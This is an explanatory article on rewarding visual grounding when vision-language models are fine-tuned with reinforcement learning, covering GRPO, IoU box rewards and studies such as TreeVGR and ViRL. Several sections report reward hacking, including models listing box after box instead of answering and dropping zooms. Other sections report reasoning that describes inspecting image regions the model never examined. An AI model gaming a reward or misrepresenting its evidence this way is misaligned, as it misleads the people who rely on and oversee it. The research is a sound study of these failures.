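# Rewarding intermediate visual grounding when vision-language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning

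## How vision-language models are fine-tuned with rewards

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Late in training, developers often improve such a model with rewards. The model writes several responses to a question about a picture, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer, but researchers have also begun to reward the steps before it, especially locating the right object in the image. They hope this will produce more accurate answers and reasoning that people can check. Most published experiments use open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

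In a safety check on a building site, for example, the model receives a photograph and has to judge whether the worker in it is wearing a helmet. It should first locate the worker, then examine the head, and only then answer.

### Images, boxes and overlap

Most current vision-language models have three main parts, which *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes in detail. A vision encoder divides the picture into a grid of small patches, for example 14 by 14 pixels each, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector converts these lists into the form that the language model takes as input for words. The language model then processes the patches and the question as one sequence and writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

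The model outputs text, so it must also write positions in the image as text. It usually does this with a bounding box, an upright rectangle around an object, written as four numbers. In the helmet case, the model might write that the worker stands in the box (100, 100, 300, 500), that a yellow hard hat covers the head, and that the answer is yes. The four numbers are the left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels. Some models round positions to a fixed set of levels, each with its own token, while others write plain digits. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit suggest that digits may work better because the language model has already learned something about numerical order from text.

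Grounding means tying a statement to the part of the image that supports it, and a box makes grounding measurable. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose an annotator drew the worker's box at (100, 100, 300, 500) and the model wrote (150, 100, 350, 500), which is the right size but 50 pixels too far right. Each box covers 200 × 400 = 80,000 pixels. They share 150 × 400 = 60,000 pixels and together cover 80,000 + 80,000 − 60,000 = 100,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 100 pixels, it drops to 40,000 / 120,000, or 0.33. A box around an entire 1,000 by 800 photograph contains the whole worker but scores only 0.1, because the excess area increases the total.

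A model can write a fluent sentence about a yellow hard hat that isn't in the image. Drawing on earlier research, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit attribute such invented details to the model's excessive reliance on what usually follows in text, with the image mattering less as the response grows longer. Asking for a box commits the model to a location that someone can check. But they also cite work that found no causal link between training on grounding and fewer invented objects, in either question answering or captioning, so the benefit of grounding has to be shown by experiment.

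### Imitation and reward

Developers have two main ways to teach a model to respond like this. In supervised fine-tuning, a person or a stronger model writes an example response with the box, the remark about the hat and the answer. Training then raises the probability of each token in the example given the tokens before it. This pulls the model towards the example's wording even if it would have written an equally good response in other words.

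In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates responses and a scoring rule supplied by the developers rates them. Each complete sampled response, including both the reasoning and the answer, is called a rollout. Developers don't have to write example solutions, but they do have to define success in a form that a computer can apply thousands of times. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) separates training against a program, such as an exact-match check or a unit test, from preference tuning, where the judge is a model trained on people's preferences. Rewards for visual grounding come in both kinds. Computing an IoU takes a few lines of arithmetic, while judging whether a written description fits a picture generally takes another model.

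The two methods often work in sequence. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained a text-only model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated supervised and reinforcement stages. It concluded that both methods were indispensable, with supervised examples needed for tasks where nobody can define a reliable reward.

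### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and much of the work on images. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced it to save memory and computation. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the main one, to predict the reward, and reinforces responses that earn more than predicted. GRPO removes the second model and estimates the expected reward from the other rollouts for the same question.

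One round begins with sampling. For each question the current model writes a group of rollouts: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. A scoring rule then gives every rollout a reward *r*. In *DeepSeek-R1* this was the sum of an accuracy reward for the right final answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. Next comes the advantage, which expresses how far a rollout lies above or below its group:

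*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four rollouts answer the helmet question for a photograph where the worker is wearing one. Two answer yes and receive a reward of 1, and two answer no and receive 0. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for each correct rollout and −1 for each wrong one. If only one rollout is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A rare success therefore gets a stronger push than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero, and the group doesn't push the model in any direction.

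In the last step, training updates the model by raising the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. Two mechanisms keep the change small. The first uses the ratio of each token's probability under the new model to its probability under the model that generated the rollout. Once the update moves this ratio outside a band around 1, moving it further brings no gain. If the band extends 0.2 on either side, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has become 1.2 times as likely. The second mechanism is a penalty that grows as the model diverges from a fixed reference copy. The model then samples new groups of rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

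In this basic form, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. The four numbers of the box, the remark about the hat and the word "yes" all get +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* that a single final score gives little guidance on whether a failure came from perception or from the logic that followed.

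### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, sometimes with a small bonus for format. In the helmet case, a program compares the model's yes or no with the known answer and ignores the rest of the output. A process reward depends on one or more steps before the answer. Here it could be the IoU between the model's box and the annotator's, or 1 if the box is close enough and 0 otherwise.

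Shao and colleagues also described a version of GRPO for process rewards, which scores each step separately and normalises all the step scores in the group together. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and the steps after it. Suppose the four helmet rollouts each have two steps, a box and an answer, and each step scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the rollouts cover the four possible combinations, the eight scores again have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the advantages are as follows.

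| Rollout | Box | Answer | Outcome reward only: all tokens | Step scores: box tokens | Step scores: answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | wrong | right | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| C | right | wrong | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | wrong | wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 |

In rollout B, the model draws its box around the wrong object, say a stack of pipes, and answers yes, which happens to be correct. This is an ungrounded correct answer. The outcome reward reinforces B's box exactly as much as the correct box in A, and it penalizes the correct box in C for a later mistake. Step scores only partly restore the difference between good and bad boxes. B's box ends at 0 rather than below it because credit for the lucky answer also counts toward the box and cancels its penalty.

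The outcome reward can still reinforce correct boxes indirectly. If responses with a correct box reach the right answer more often, then over thousands of questions correct boxes will receive higher advantages than wrong ones. This takes longer when the model can often answer correctly without locating anything. On a yes-or-no question, for example, a random guess is right half the time, so the reward is a noisy signal of whether the box was correct.

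The term "process reward" describes what is scored, not which tokens receive the credit. A developer can assign a step's score to that step's tokens, as in the table, or add it to the answer's score and treat the rollout as a single unit. Developers can also check steps in different ways. A formula such as IoU needs an annotated box for every training image, while a trained step checker, like the one Min and colleagues built, compares written claims with the picture.

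### Origins in text-only mathematics

The distinction between process- and outcome-based feedback is older than its use with images. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) made the first comprehensive comparison of the two, using a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer separately from trace error, the share of *correctly answered* problems in which human annotators found at least one mistake in the reasoning.

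Two models had similar final-answer error rates but very different trace error rates. The researchers fine-tuned one on its own solutions that ended in the right number, so it learned from final answers alone. The other learned to imitate solutions that people had written out step by step, which Uesato and colleagues count as process-based training. When a separate scoring model picked the best of 96 attempts, the answer-trained model got 16.6% of the final answers wrong and the imitator 14.8%. But the answer-trained model had a trace error of 12.4%, against 4.4% for the imitator. The trace error figures are noisy. The 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% if both annotators had to spot a mistake, or as high as 22.8% if only one did.

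Surprisingly, some scoring models trained only on whether final answers were right or wrong agreed more closely with human labels for individual steps than with their own training labels. Reinforcement learning against such a model reduced the trace error of the answer-trained approach to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to GSM8K, but it does mean that outcome labels can, in some settings, provide a usable check on the steps.

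Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported a clearer win for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used MATH, a much harder set of problems, and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps, compared with the 9,856 that Uesato and colleagues had trained on. They used the labels to train a verifier that rated candidate solutions, rather than to reward the model that wrote them. The system with step labels solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), process supervision improved performance by about 8% over outcome supervision. The result does not contradict the near-tie on final answers at DeepMind, because OpenAI used harder problems and about eighty times as many labels, but it is unclear which of these differences produced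 the gain.

By contrast, DeepSeek-AI then used only rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks for DeepSeek-R1. It listed process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, among its unsuccessful attempts. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. It also wrote that using a trained model to provide rewards inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score without doing the task better, and that retraining the reward model takes more computation. DeepSeek-AI added that its failures do not prove the approach cannot work, and that process reward models are still good at ranking finished responses.

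### Why perception brought step rewards back

These objections are weaker in the helmet case than in a mathematical proof. "Locate the worker" is a well-defined step that can be checked against the picture. Min and colleagues argue that the same is true of many steps in visual reasoning, because they are claims about objects, attributes or positions that a checker can compare directly with the image. If the image has an annotated box, the check is simple arithmetic and needs no trained scorer. Reward hacking is still a concern, since a model can exploit a formula just as it can exploit a trained scorer.

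Strong models also still fail at perception. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the model sees coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

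The 73% figure partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues built the test. They kept only starting questions that at least one of five calibration models had failed, so the figure describes errors in a set selected for errors. The finding about longer reasoning is more relevant to step rewards. If a model has miscounted the mugs, writing more about the wrong count will rarely correct it, so an outcome reward that only encourages longer reasoning may leave the error uncorrected.

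Inspecting an image more does not guarantee a better reading of it. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), an independent run of 161 tasks on scientific images, let models execute code and use tools to examine the images. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher, 60% versus 59%.

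## What a reward on the final answer alone teaches

When a model is asked whether a worker is wearing a helmet, an outcome reward gives the same credit for finding the helmet in the image as for correctly guessing that there is one. How much this matters depends on how often guesses succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a model finds the right region of the image in 60% of its rollouts and then answers correctly 90% of the time. In the other 40% it looks in the wrong place and guesses, and 40% of those guesses are right. In 100 rollouts, the model would on average find the right region and answer correctly in 54, find it but answer incorrectly in 6, guess correctly in 16, and guess incorrectly in 24.

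| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right region | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong region | 16 | 24 |

The model answers correctly in 70 rollouts and earns the reward each time, but 16 of those answers (23%) are ungrounded.

On average, training still favours the right region. With 70% of a large group correct, GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.655 and each wrong one −1.528. The average advantage is therefore +0.44 for rollouts with the right region and −0.65 for those with the wrong region. If guesses are right 80% of the time because the question has an obvious likely answer, the model is right in 86% of rollouts, and 37% of the rewarded ones are ungrounded. The gap between the two averages then shrinks from 1.09 to 0.29. It disappears if guessing is as accurate as looking, and if guessing is more accurate, the reward teaches the model to stop looking.

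*From Illusion to Intention* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this last case is a real danger. A visual search takes several steps, any of which can go wrong, while a plausible guess takes only one.

### Requiring coordinates without checking them

One response is to require the model to output the location of the image region it is using, without scoring that location for accuracy. This avoids the cost of annotated boxes.

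Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, trained models to mix ordinary sentences with bounding boxes in their reasoning. The boxes are only text. The model receives no enlarged view after writing one, so any benefit has to come from the effect of the coordinates on the words that follow. The reward has three parts:

reward = format + count + answer

The format reward gives 0.5 for each of two correctly placed pairs of tags, one around the initial reasoning and one around a passage of rethinking. It adds another 0.5 if the response contains at least one box, which a program detects by searching for four integers separated by commas. The count reward applies only to counting questions and gives 0.5 if the number of boxes equals the true number of objects. The answer reward gives 1 if GPT-4o judges the answer correct, plus up to 0.1 for wording similar to the reference answer. A rollout can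 therefore score 1.5 with a wrong answer and a box around an irrelevant part of the image. However, once every rollout in a group contains a box, the 0.5 for the box raises all their rewards equally, so it cancels out of the advantage and no longer affects what the model learns.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on just 20 questions, taken from datasets on spatial relations (VSR) and counting (TallyQA). As scored by GPT-4o, its accuracy on VSR rose to 72.9%, from 49.5% when the untrained model answered directly. On TallyQA it rose from 40.8% to 47.8%.

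The boxes also improved, although no part of the reward depended on their position. Fan and colleagues measured the overlap (IoU) between the combined area of the model's boxes and that of the annotated boxes. With the same prompt, training raised the average IoU from 0.12 to 0.33 on VSR, from 0.11 to 0.45 on TallyQA, and from 0.27 to 0.49 on GQA, which supplied none of the training questions. InternVL3-2B, a model from a different family, also improved on all three sets.

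Part of this gain may come from giving boxes more often rather than placing them better. A response without a box scores zero, and Fan and colleagues note that the untrained models tended to give either boxes or an answer, but not both. The overlap is also still modest, since an IoU of 0.33 matches the score of the worker's box when it was off by half its width. The boxes don't always agree with the text around them either. In one published example, the model writes that there are six zebras but lists seven boxes, and seven is correct.

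In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) first tested how ordinary outcome training changes the way a model looks at images. They had GPT-4o count behaviours in 300 responses to spatial questions from the SAT-2 benchmark. Before GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B examined an average of 1.44 image regions per question and answered 38% correctly. After GRPO with rewards for the answer and basic format, it answered 48% correctly but still examined only 1.8 regions. It had also stopped setting visual subgoals, which had been rare before training, and it never went back to reconsider a region.

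Their own system, ViGoRL, attaches a point in the image to every reasoning step. Before any reinforcement learning, the model learns this habit by imitation. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes a step with a point, branches into alternative next steps, and follows the branches until they reach an answer. A judge scores the answers, and the scores pass back up the tree so that the search spends more effort on promising branches. From 1,500 prompts this produced about 30,000 reasoning traces, some of which include a false start and a correction. The small model imitates the traces, and GRPO then refines it with the reward

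*R* = *λ*₁ × format + *λ*₂ × task

where the two *λ* are weights. The task score measures whether the answer is correct. The format score is 1 only if the tags are right and every coordinate reference is valid, and nobody labels where the points should fall. In a second version, the model receives an enlarged crop around each point it chooses. That version also pays 0.2 for each crop centre at least 10 pixels from all earlier ones, up to four times, which rewards looking in different places whether or not they are relevant.

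On the full SAT-2 validation set, the 3-billion-parameter ViGoRL reached 62.9%, compared with 50.0% for plain GRPO on the same base model. Sarch and colleagues also trained a version with the same kind of tree search, imitation and GRPO but no coordinates, and it reached 58.7%. Grounding therefore accounts for about 4 of the 13 percentage points, and the rest comes from imitating the larger model's reasoning. On BLINK, a benchmark unlike the training data, grounding added about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.3 points on each score. On RoboSpatial, plain GRPO scored slightly higher than ViGoRL, 69.7% against 67.1%, though the margins of error there are about 6 points.

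People who checked the points against the accompanying text judged 72.8% of them to be in the right place. Together with the better boxes from GRIT, this is the strongest case for leaving locations unscored. If a model can already locate objects fairly well, rewarding correct answers may indirectly improve its grounding enough. *Look Before You Reason* (October 2026) still relies mainly on this effect. Its reward prioritizes the correct answer and only weakly supervises finding the relevant region.

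But the outcome reward did not create ViGoRL's grounding. When Sarch and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the model never produced the required format. ViGoRL still put more than a quarter of its points in the wrong place after training. Neither the human ratings nor the average IoU measures how often a wrong location comes with a correct answer, which is what matters for the lucky-guess problem.

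### How often correct answers are ungrounded

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this directly with ViEBench, a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution photographs of shops, streets, industrial sites and daily life. Half the questions test perception, such as identifying a colour, and half test reasoning, which requires combining a visual detail with prior knowledge. For each question, annotators drew a box around the smallest area needed to answer it. The boxes average 0.32% of the image for perception questions and 0.63% for reasoning questions, a size intended to force models to zoom in.

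The models crop the image as they reason, so their crops show where they looked. Li and colleagues count a response as grounded if the overlap between the crop and the annotated box covers more than half of either one. Unlike IoU, this test doesn't penalise a crop for including some surroundings. It is also very lenient, since a crop of the entire photograph contains the annotated box and passes.

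The table gives the four possible outcomes as percentages, with perception questions before the slash and reasoning questions after it.

| Model | Right region, right answer | Right region, wrong answer | Wrong region, right answer | Wrong region, wrong answer | Questions with a zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | 54 / 40 | 12 / 23 | 24 / 23 | 11 / 15 | 95 / 80 |
| Thyme | 38 / 29 | 0 / 0 | 44 / 57 | 19 / 14 | 16 / 7 |
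| DeepEyes | 41 / 27 | 3 / 13 | 38 / 33 | 18 / 27 | 100 / 100 |
| Mini-o3 | 65 / 47 | 10 / 28 | 8 / 11 | 17 / 14 | 97 / 97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66 / 57 | 7 / 10 | 9 / 15 | 17 / 18 | 98 / 92 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71 / 56 | 4 / 13 | 9 / 17 | 16 / 15 | 93 / 95 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62 / 54 | 7 / 13 | 11 / 18 | 20 / 16 | 100 / 95 |

Thyme's 57% is only 4 answers out of 7, so it is very weak evidence, even though it looks like the most alarming number here. The percentages only add up if they cover just the questions on which a model zoomed, and Thyme zoomed on 7 of the 100 reasoning questions. Its 44% on perception is 7 out of 16.

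DeepEyes provides firmer evidence because it zoomed in every time. It answered 79 of the 100 perception questions correctly, but cropped the wrong region in 38 of those 79 cases. On reasoning questions, it cropped the wrong region for 33 of its 60 correct answers. For Qwen3-VL-32B, about one in nine correct answers was ungrounded on perception questions, and just under one in four on reasoning questions.

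One of the Thyme cases is an example of an ungrounded correct answer. The task is to identify the colour of the hat worn by the child in the yellow shirt. Thyme generates reasoning that correctly includes zooming in on the child, but its coordinates select an irrelevant patch of background, completely outside the annotated box. Its answer is still correct. A person reading only the text would conclude that the model had checked the hat.

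Li and colleagues suggest that Thyme may have used the wider scene instead of the crop. This is plausible because the model still has the whole photograph as input and may have made out the hat there before it cropped anything, so its answer may not have been a lucky guess. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no zoom tool in this test, answered 74% of the perception questions correctly, compared with 79% for DeepEyes, so many of these details are visible without zooming. An ungrounded correct answer on ViEBench therefore shows that the crop did not supply the evidence, but the model may still have seen the object in the full photograph.

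The benchmark also can't show how much of this comes from the reward. Wang and colleagues describe DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner as trained with outcome-based methods, but the seven models also differ in size, data and starting point.

Finding the right region does not guarantee a right answer. Mini-o3 located the evidence in 78% of cases on both perception and reasoning questions, but its accuracy fell from 73% on perception to 58% on reasoning. Pixel Reasoner cropped an image almost perfectly around a child, then described the standing child as sitting. A reward for location would have given that step full credit.

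### When the reward teaches a model to stop zooming

Wang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They use the term "illusion of thinking with images" for when a model appears to inspect a picture but the inspection contributes little to its answer. On V*, a test of searching for small details in 191 high-resolution images, DeepEyes answered 89.1% of questions correctly but scored only 57% on a measure of how much of the annotated evidence its zooms covered.

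They distinguish several ways this happens. Some zooms are superficial, landing on regions unrelated to the question. Others are spurious and pick up a misleading cue. In the worst cases, the model describes content that isn't in the crop and reaches a wrong answer because of it. Wang and colleagues also describe a less visible risk, in which the model zooms in on a relevant but incomplete region and stops there. In the helmet case, that might be a crop of the worker's shoulders and chin. The output looks well supported even though the decisive evidence is outside the crop.

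When Wang and colleagues trained the model with rewards for the answer and format alone, its accuracy on V* rose from 71.4% to 87.6%. During the same run, its use of zooming rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. They attribute the fall to clumsy early zooms, which often showed the wrong part of the image. Responses with a zoom were therefore wrong more often than responses without one, and the model learned to avoid zooming. The reward did not distinguish errors caused by poor aim from errors caused by zooming itself.

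Adding a reward for every zoom doesn't solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the model zoomed much more often, accuracy dropped sharply before recovering, and the zooms became no more accurate.

Their remedy, Visual Rationale Learning (ViRL), scores each zoom by its IoU with an annotated region. If *u* is the IoU and *h* a threshold, one zoom earns

*b* × sign(*u* − *h*) + *η* × ⌊max(0, *u* − *h*) / *d*⌋

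The first term adds *b* if the overlap exceeds the threshold *h* and subtracts *b* if it falls short. The second adds a bonus *η* for each full step of size *d* above the threshold (the brackets mean rounding down). For example, with the made-up values *b* = 0.5, *h* = 0.3, and *η* = *d* = 0.1, a zoom with an IoU of 0.65 scores 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8, one with an IoU of 0.2 scores −0.5, and not zooming scores 0. The total reward is the answer and format rewards plus the average score over all zooms, minus a penalty for redundant ones.

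These numbers also show why the threshold is hard to set. A model that rarely meets it does better by not zooming, and with a threshold of 0.5, the model did go back to answering without zooming. With a threshold of 0.2, it kept zooming but less precisely. Wang and colleagues therefore start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improves.

ViRL also adjusts the credit within each rollout. In a successful rollout, it gives the tokens of an accurate zoom more than the normal advantage and those of an inaccurate zoom less. In a failed rollout, it penalizes an inaccurate zoom more and an accurate one less. So it reinforces an inaccurate zoom before a lucky correct answer less strongly, but doesn't necessarily discourage it.

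| Training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correct answers on V* | Evidence covered by zooms | Zooms per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 28.2% | 2.65 |
| No reward for accurate zooms | 87.6% | zooming disappears | – |
| No adjustment of credit within rollouts | 88.9% | 78.2% | 1.17 |
| Unfiltered training questions | 79.9% | 47.3% | 1.39 |
| Full ViRL | 90.4% | 87.3% | 1.04 |

The zoom reward greatly changed where the model looked but raised accuracy only from 87.6% to 90.4%, or about five of the 191 questions. The choice of training questions affected accuracy far more. Wang and colleagues kept 8,000 of an initial 200,000 questions, removing those with large target regions, giving less weight to those a model could solve without looking closely, and discarding faulty answers and annotations. Without this filtering, accuracy was 10.5 points lower. Because the filtering both reduced the influence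 of easy questions and removed faulty labels, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from cleaner labels. But the lucky-guess arithmetic also suggests that the choice of questions matters, because even a plain outcome reward favours looking more when the model can guess fewer answers.

### Checking the sentences instead of the boxes

Many models reason about images in words alone, without drawing bounding boxes. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) check this reasoning sentence by sentence. A judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, first writes its own description of the image. It then labels each sentence as perception ("the worker is wearing a yellow hat") or reasoning ("so the worker is following the rules"), and marks each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the image. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of perception sentences marked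 unfaithful.

Two of the researchers annotated 300 responses by hand to test the judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's counts matched theirs at 0.93 for perception sentences and 0.69 for unfaithful sentences. The second figure is acceptable but not high. It is also based on totals per response, so the judge and the annotators could agree on how many sentences were unfaithful while flagging different ones.

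Uppaal and colleagues applied the method to four models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All four were trained with reinforcement learning, and one also with supervised fine-tuning. The results on MMVP, a benchmark of 300 perception questions, were as follows.

| Model | Unfaithful perception sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
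| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% |

Of the four models, the one with the most accurate answers also had the highest rate of unfaithful descriptions, and the least accurate had the lowest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but using answer accuracy to judge faithfulness would have reversed the best and worst of them. The rate also varies with the test. For ThinkLite-VL, it was 13.4% on the perception questions of MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench, which contains visual illusions and misleading questions.

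Uppaal and colleagues then tried to repair the descriptions without further training. A detector model reads the reasoning and finds the first unfaithful sentence. The original model rewrites that sentence, with up to three attempts, and continues from the corrected text. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's unfaithful rate on MMVP fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. On HallusionBench, accuracy rose by 9 points.

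In the same experiments, more faithful descriptions did not always lead to better answers. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's unfaithful rate on MMVP fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but its accuracy dropped to 32.0%. Under Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenVLThinker's unfaithful rate fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, while its accuracy fell by 3 points. The accuracy gains may therefore come partly from what a stronger model's interventions reveal about the image, and not only from the corrected sentences.

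## Rewards computed from annotated image regions

A program can easily compare a model's boxes with annotated ones, but choosing the right formula for the comparison is hard. Most formulas researchers have tried also give a high score to some unwanted response, such as a box around half the picture or a long list of guesses, and models have found several of these during training.

### Thresholds and graded scores

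A box reward can be the IoU itself, or it can be 1 if the IoU exceeds a threshold (often 0.5) and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four rollouts for the helmet photograph predict boxes for the worker with IoUs of 0, 0.10, 0.33 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, they all get a reward of 0, so the group has no effect on training, even though the last box is far better than the first. The graded reward gives them advantages of −1.23, −0.67, +0.62 and +1.29. The threshold also provides no incentive to improve a box that barely passes, since it gets the same reward as a perfect one.

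Graded rewards have the opposite weakness. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so four boxes with IoUs of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 get advantages ranging from −1.34 to +1.34, as large as those in the first group. Two careful annotators could easily disagree by more than the 0.03 separating the best and worst of these boxes. The effect is strongest when all the rollouts answer correctly, because the answer reward then cancels out and small differences between boxes decide the whole update.

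The same error in pixels also lowers IoU much more for small objects. If a box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to one side, its IoU is 0.82 for a target of 100 by 100 pixels but only 0.33 for one of 20 by 20. A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows a much larger error in pixels for a large object, such as a lorry, than for a small one, such as a word on a page.

One compromise is to use several thresholds. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes a term that averages the score at IoU thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95. A single box with an IoU of 0.8 passes two of them and gets two thirds of the credit.

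### Paying for every object found

Many questions involve more than one object, so the reward has to compare a list of predicted boxes with a list of annotated ones. An obvious approach is to look up, for each annotated box, the predicted box that overlaps it best, and average these IoUs:

recall = average over annotated boxes of (highest IoU with any predicted box)

An additional box can raise this score but never lower it, so a model that cannot reliably locate the worker can output ten boxes instead of one and receive the reward for the best of them.

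*Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeVGR, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that writes box coordinates into its reasoning before it answers. As in GRIT, the model never receives an enlarged crop. Its reward is the sum of an answer reward, a format reward and a box reward, each worth up to 1. When the box reward measured only recall, responses rapidly grew longer as the model listed box after box. In testing, this version never reached an answer and scored 0% on all three benchmarks. Its average IoU on one of them was still 78.3%, against 44.0% for the finished system, evidently because the IoU measure, like the recall reward, did not penalize extra boxes.

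This collapse could have happened because GRPO compares responses only within a group. At first, longer lists of boxes earn slightly more than shorter ones, so the lists grow. Once every rollout in a group runs out of room before answering, they all lose the answer reward equally, and only recall distinguishes them. The size of the box reward does not explain the collapse, because a gain of at most 1 is not worth losing the answer reward.

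Shen, Liu and colleagues had encountered redundant boxes a few months earlier in *VLM-R1* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to detect objects with a reward based on average precision, a standard score for object detectors, and the model began outputting boxes that matched nothing. To fix this, they scaled down the reward when a response contained more boxes than the annotation.

Wang and colleagues instead added a second average, which starts from the predicted boxes:

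precision = average over predicted boxes of (highest IoU with any annotated box)

box reward = (recall + precision) / 2

A box in an empty part of the image now lowers precision. A model rewarded for precision alone could exploit the reward just as easily, by naming only the object it is most sure of. In one run with this reward, the model did tend to leave out some objects, and its average IoU ended at 20.6%.

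With a plain average of recall and precision, scattered guesses can still score slightly higher than one mediocre box, although they no longer beat a fairly good one. Suppose the photograph contains one target, and the model writes 20 boxes, one exact and 19 elsewhere. Recall is 1, precision is 0.05, and the reward is 0.525. A single box with an IoU of 0.5 scores 0.5.

### How much the box reward added in TreeVGR

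The researchers first trained the model to imitate 35,000 written examples with several boxes each. To teach it to correct itself, they had inserted a random wrong box into 4,700 of these examples, followed by a remark that the box seemed wrong. They then trained the model with GRPO on 37,000 questions with annotated boxes.

Wang and colleagues also built TreeBench, a test for this kind of reasoning. It has 405 questions, most of them multiple-choice with four options, about crowded photographs in which the relevant objects cover 3% of the image on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 54.8%. Scores are low partly because the researchers discarded any question that four strong models all answered correctly.

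TreeVGR outscored the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 16.8 percentage points on V* and 12.6 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which both use high-resolution images, and by 13.4 on TreeBench. These gains reflect the entire pipeline, and runs with parts of it removed show how much came from the boxes.

| Training | TreeBench answers | TreeBench average IoU | V* answers | MME-RealWorld-Lite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
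| None | 37.0 | – | 71.2 | 42.3 |
| Imitation | 39.0 | 23.4 | 76.4 | 48.4 |
| Imitation, then answer and format rewards | 38.0 | 27.2 | 87.9 | 51.6 |
| The same plus recall | 0.0 | 78.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same plus precision | 45.4 | 20.6 | 89.5 | 52.6 |
| The same plus both (TreeVGR) | 50.4 | 44.0 | 91.1 | 54.9 |

(The starting score on V* is 71.2% here but 74.3% in the comparison that yields the gain of 16.8 points.)

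The box reward added 12.4 points on TreeBench, 3.2 on V* and 3.3 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. The TreeBench increase is about 50 questions, nearly the whole gain on that test. The V* increase is about six questions out of 191, close to the five that ViRL gained there by rewarding accurate zooms. Most of the improvement on V* appeared without any box reward. The researchers attribute that part to the training questions, many of which come from V*'s own training set.

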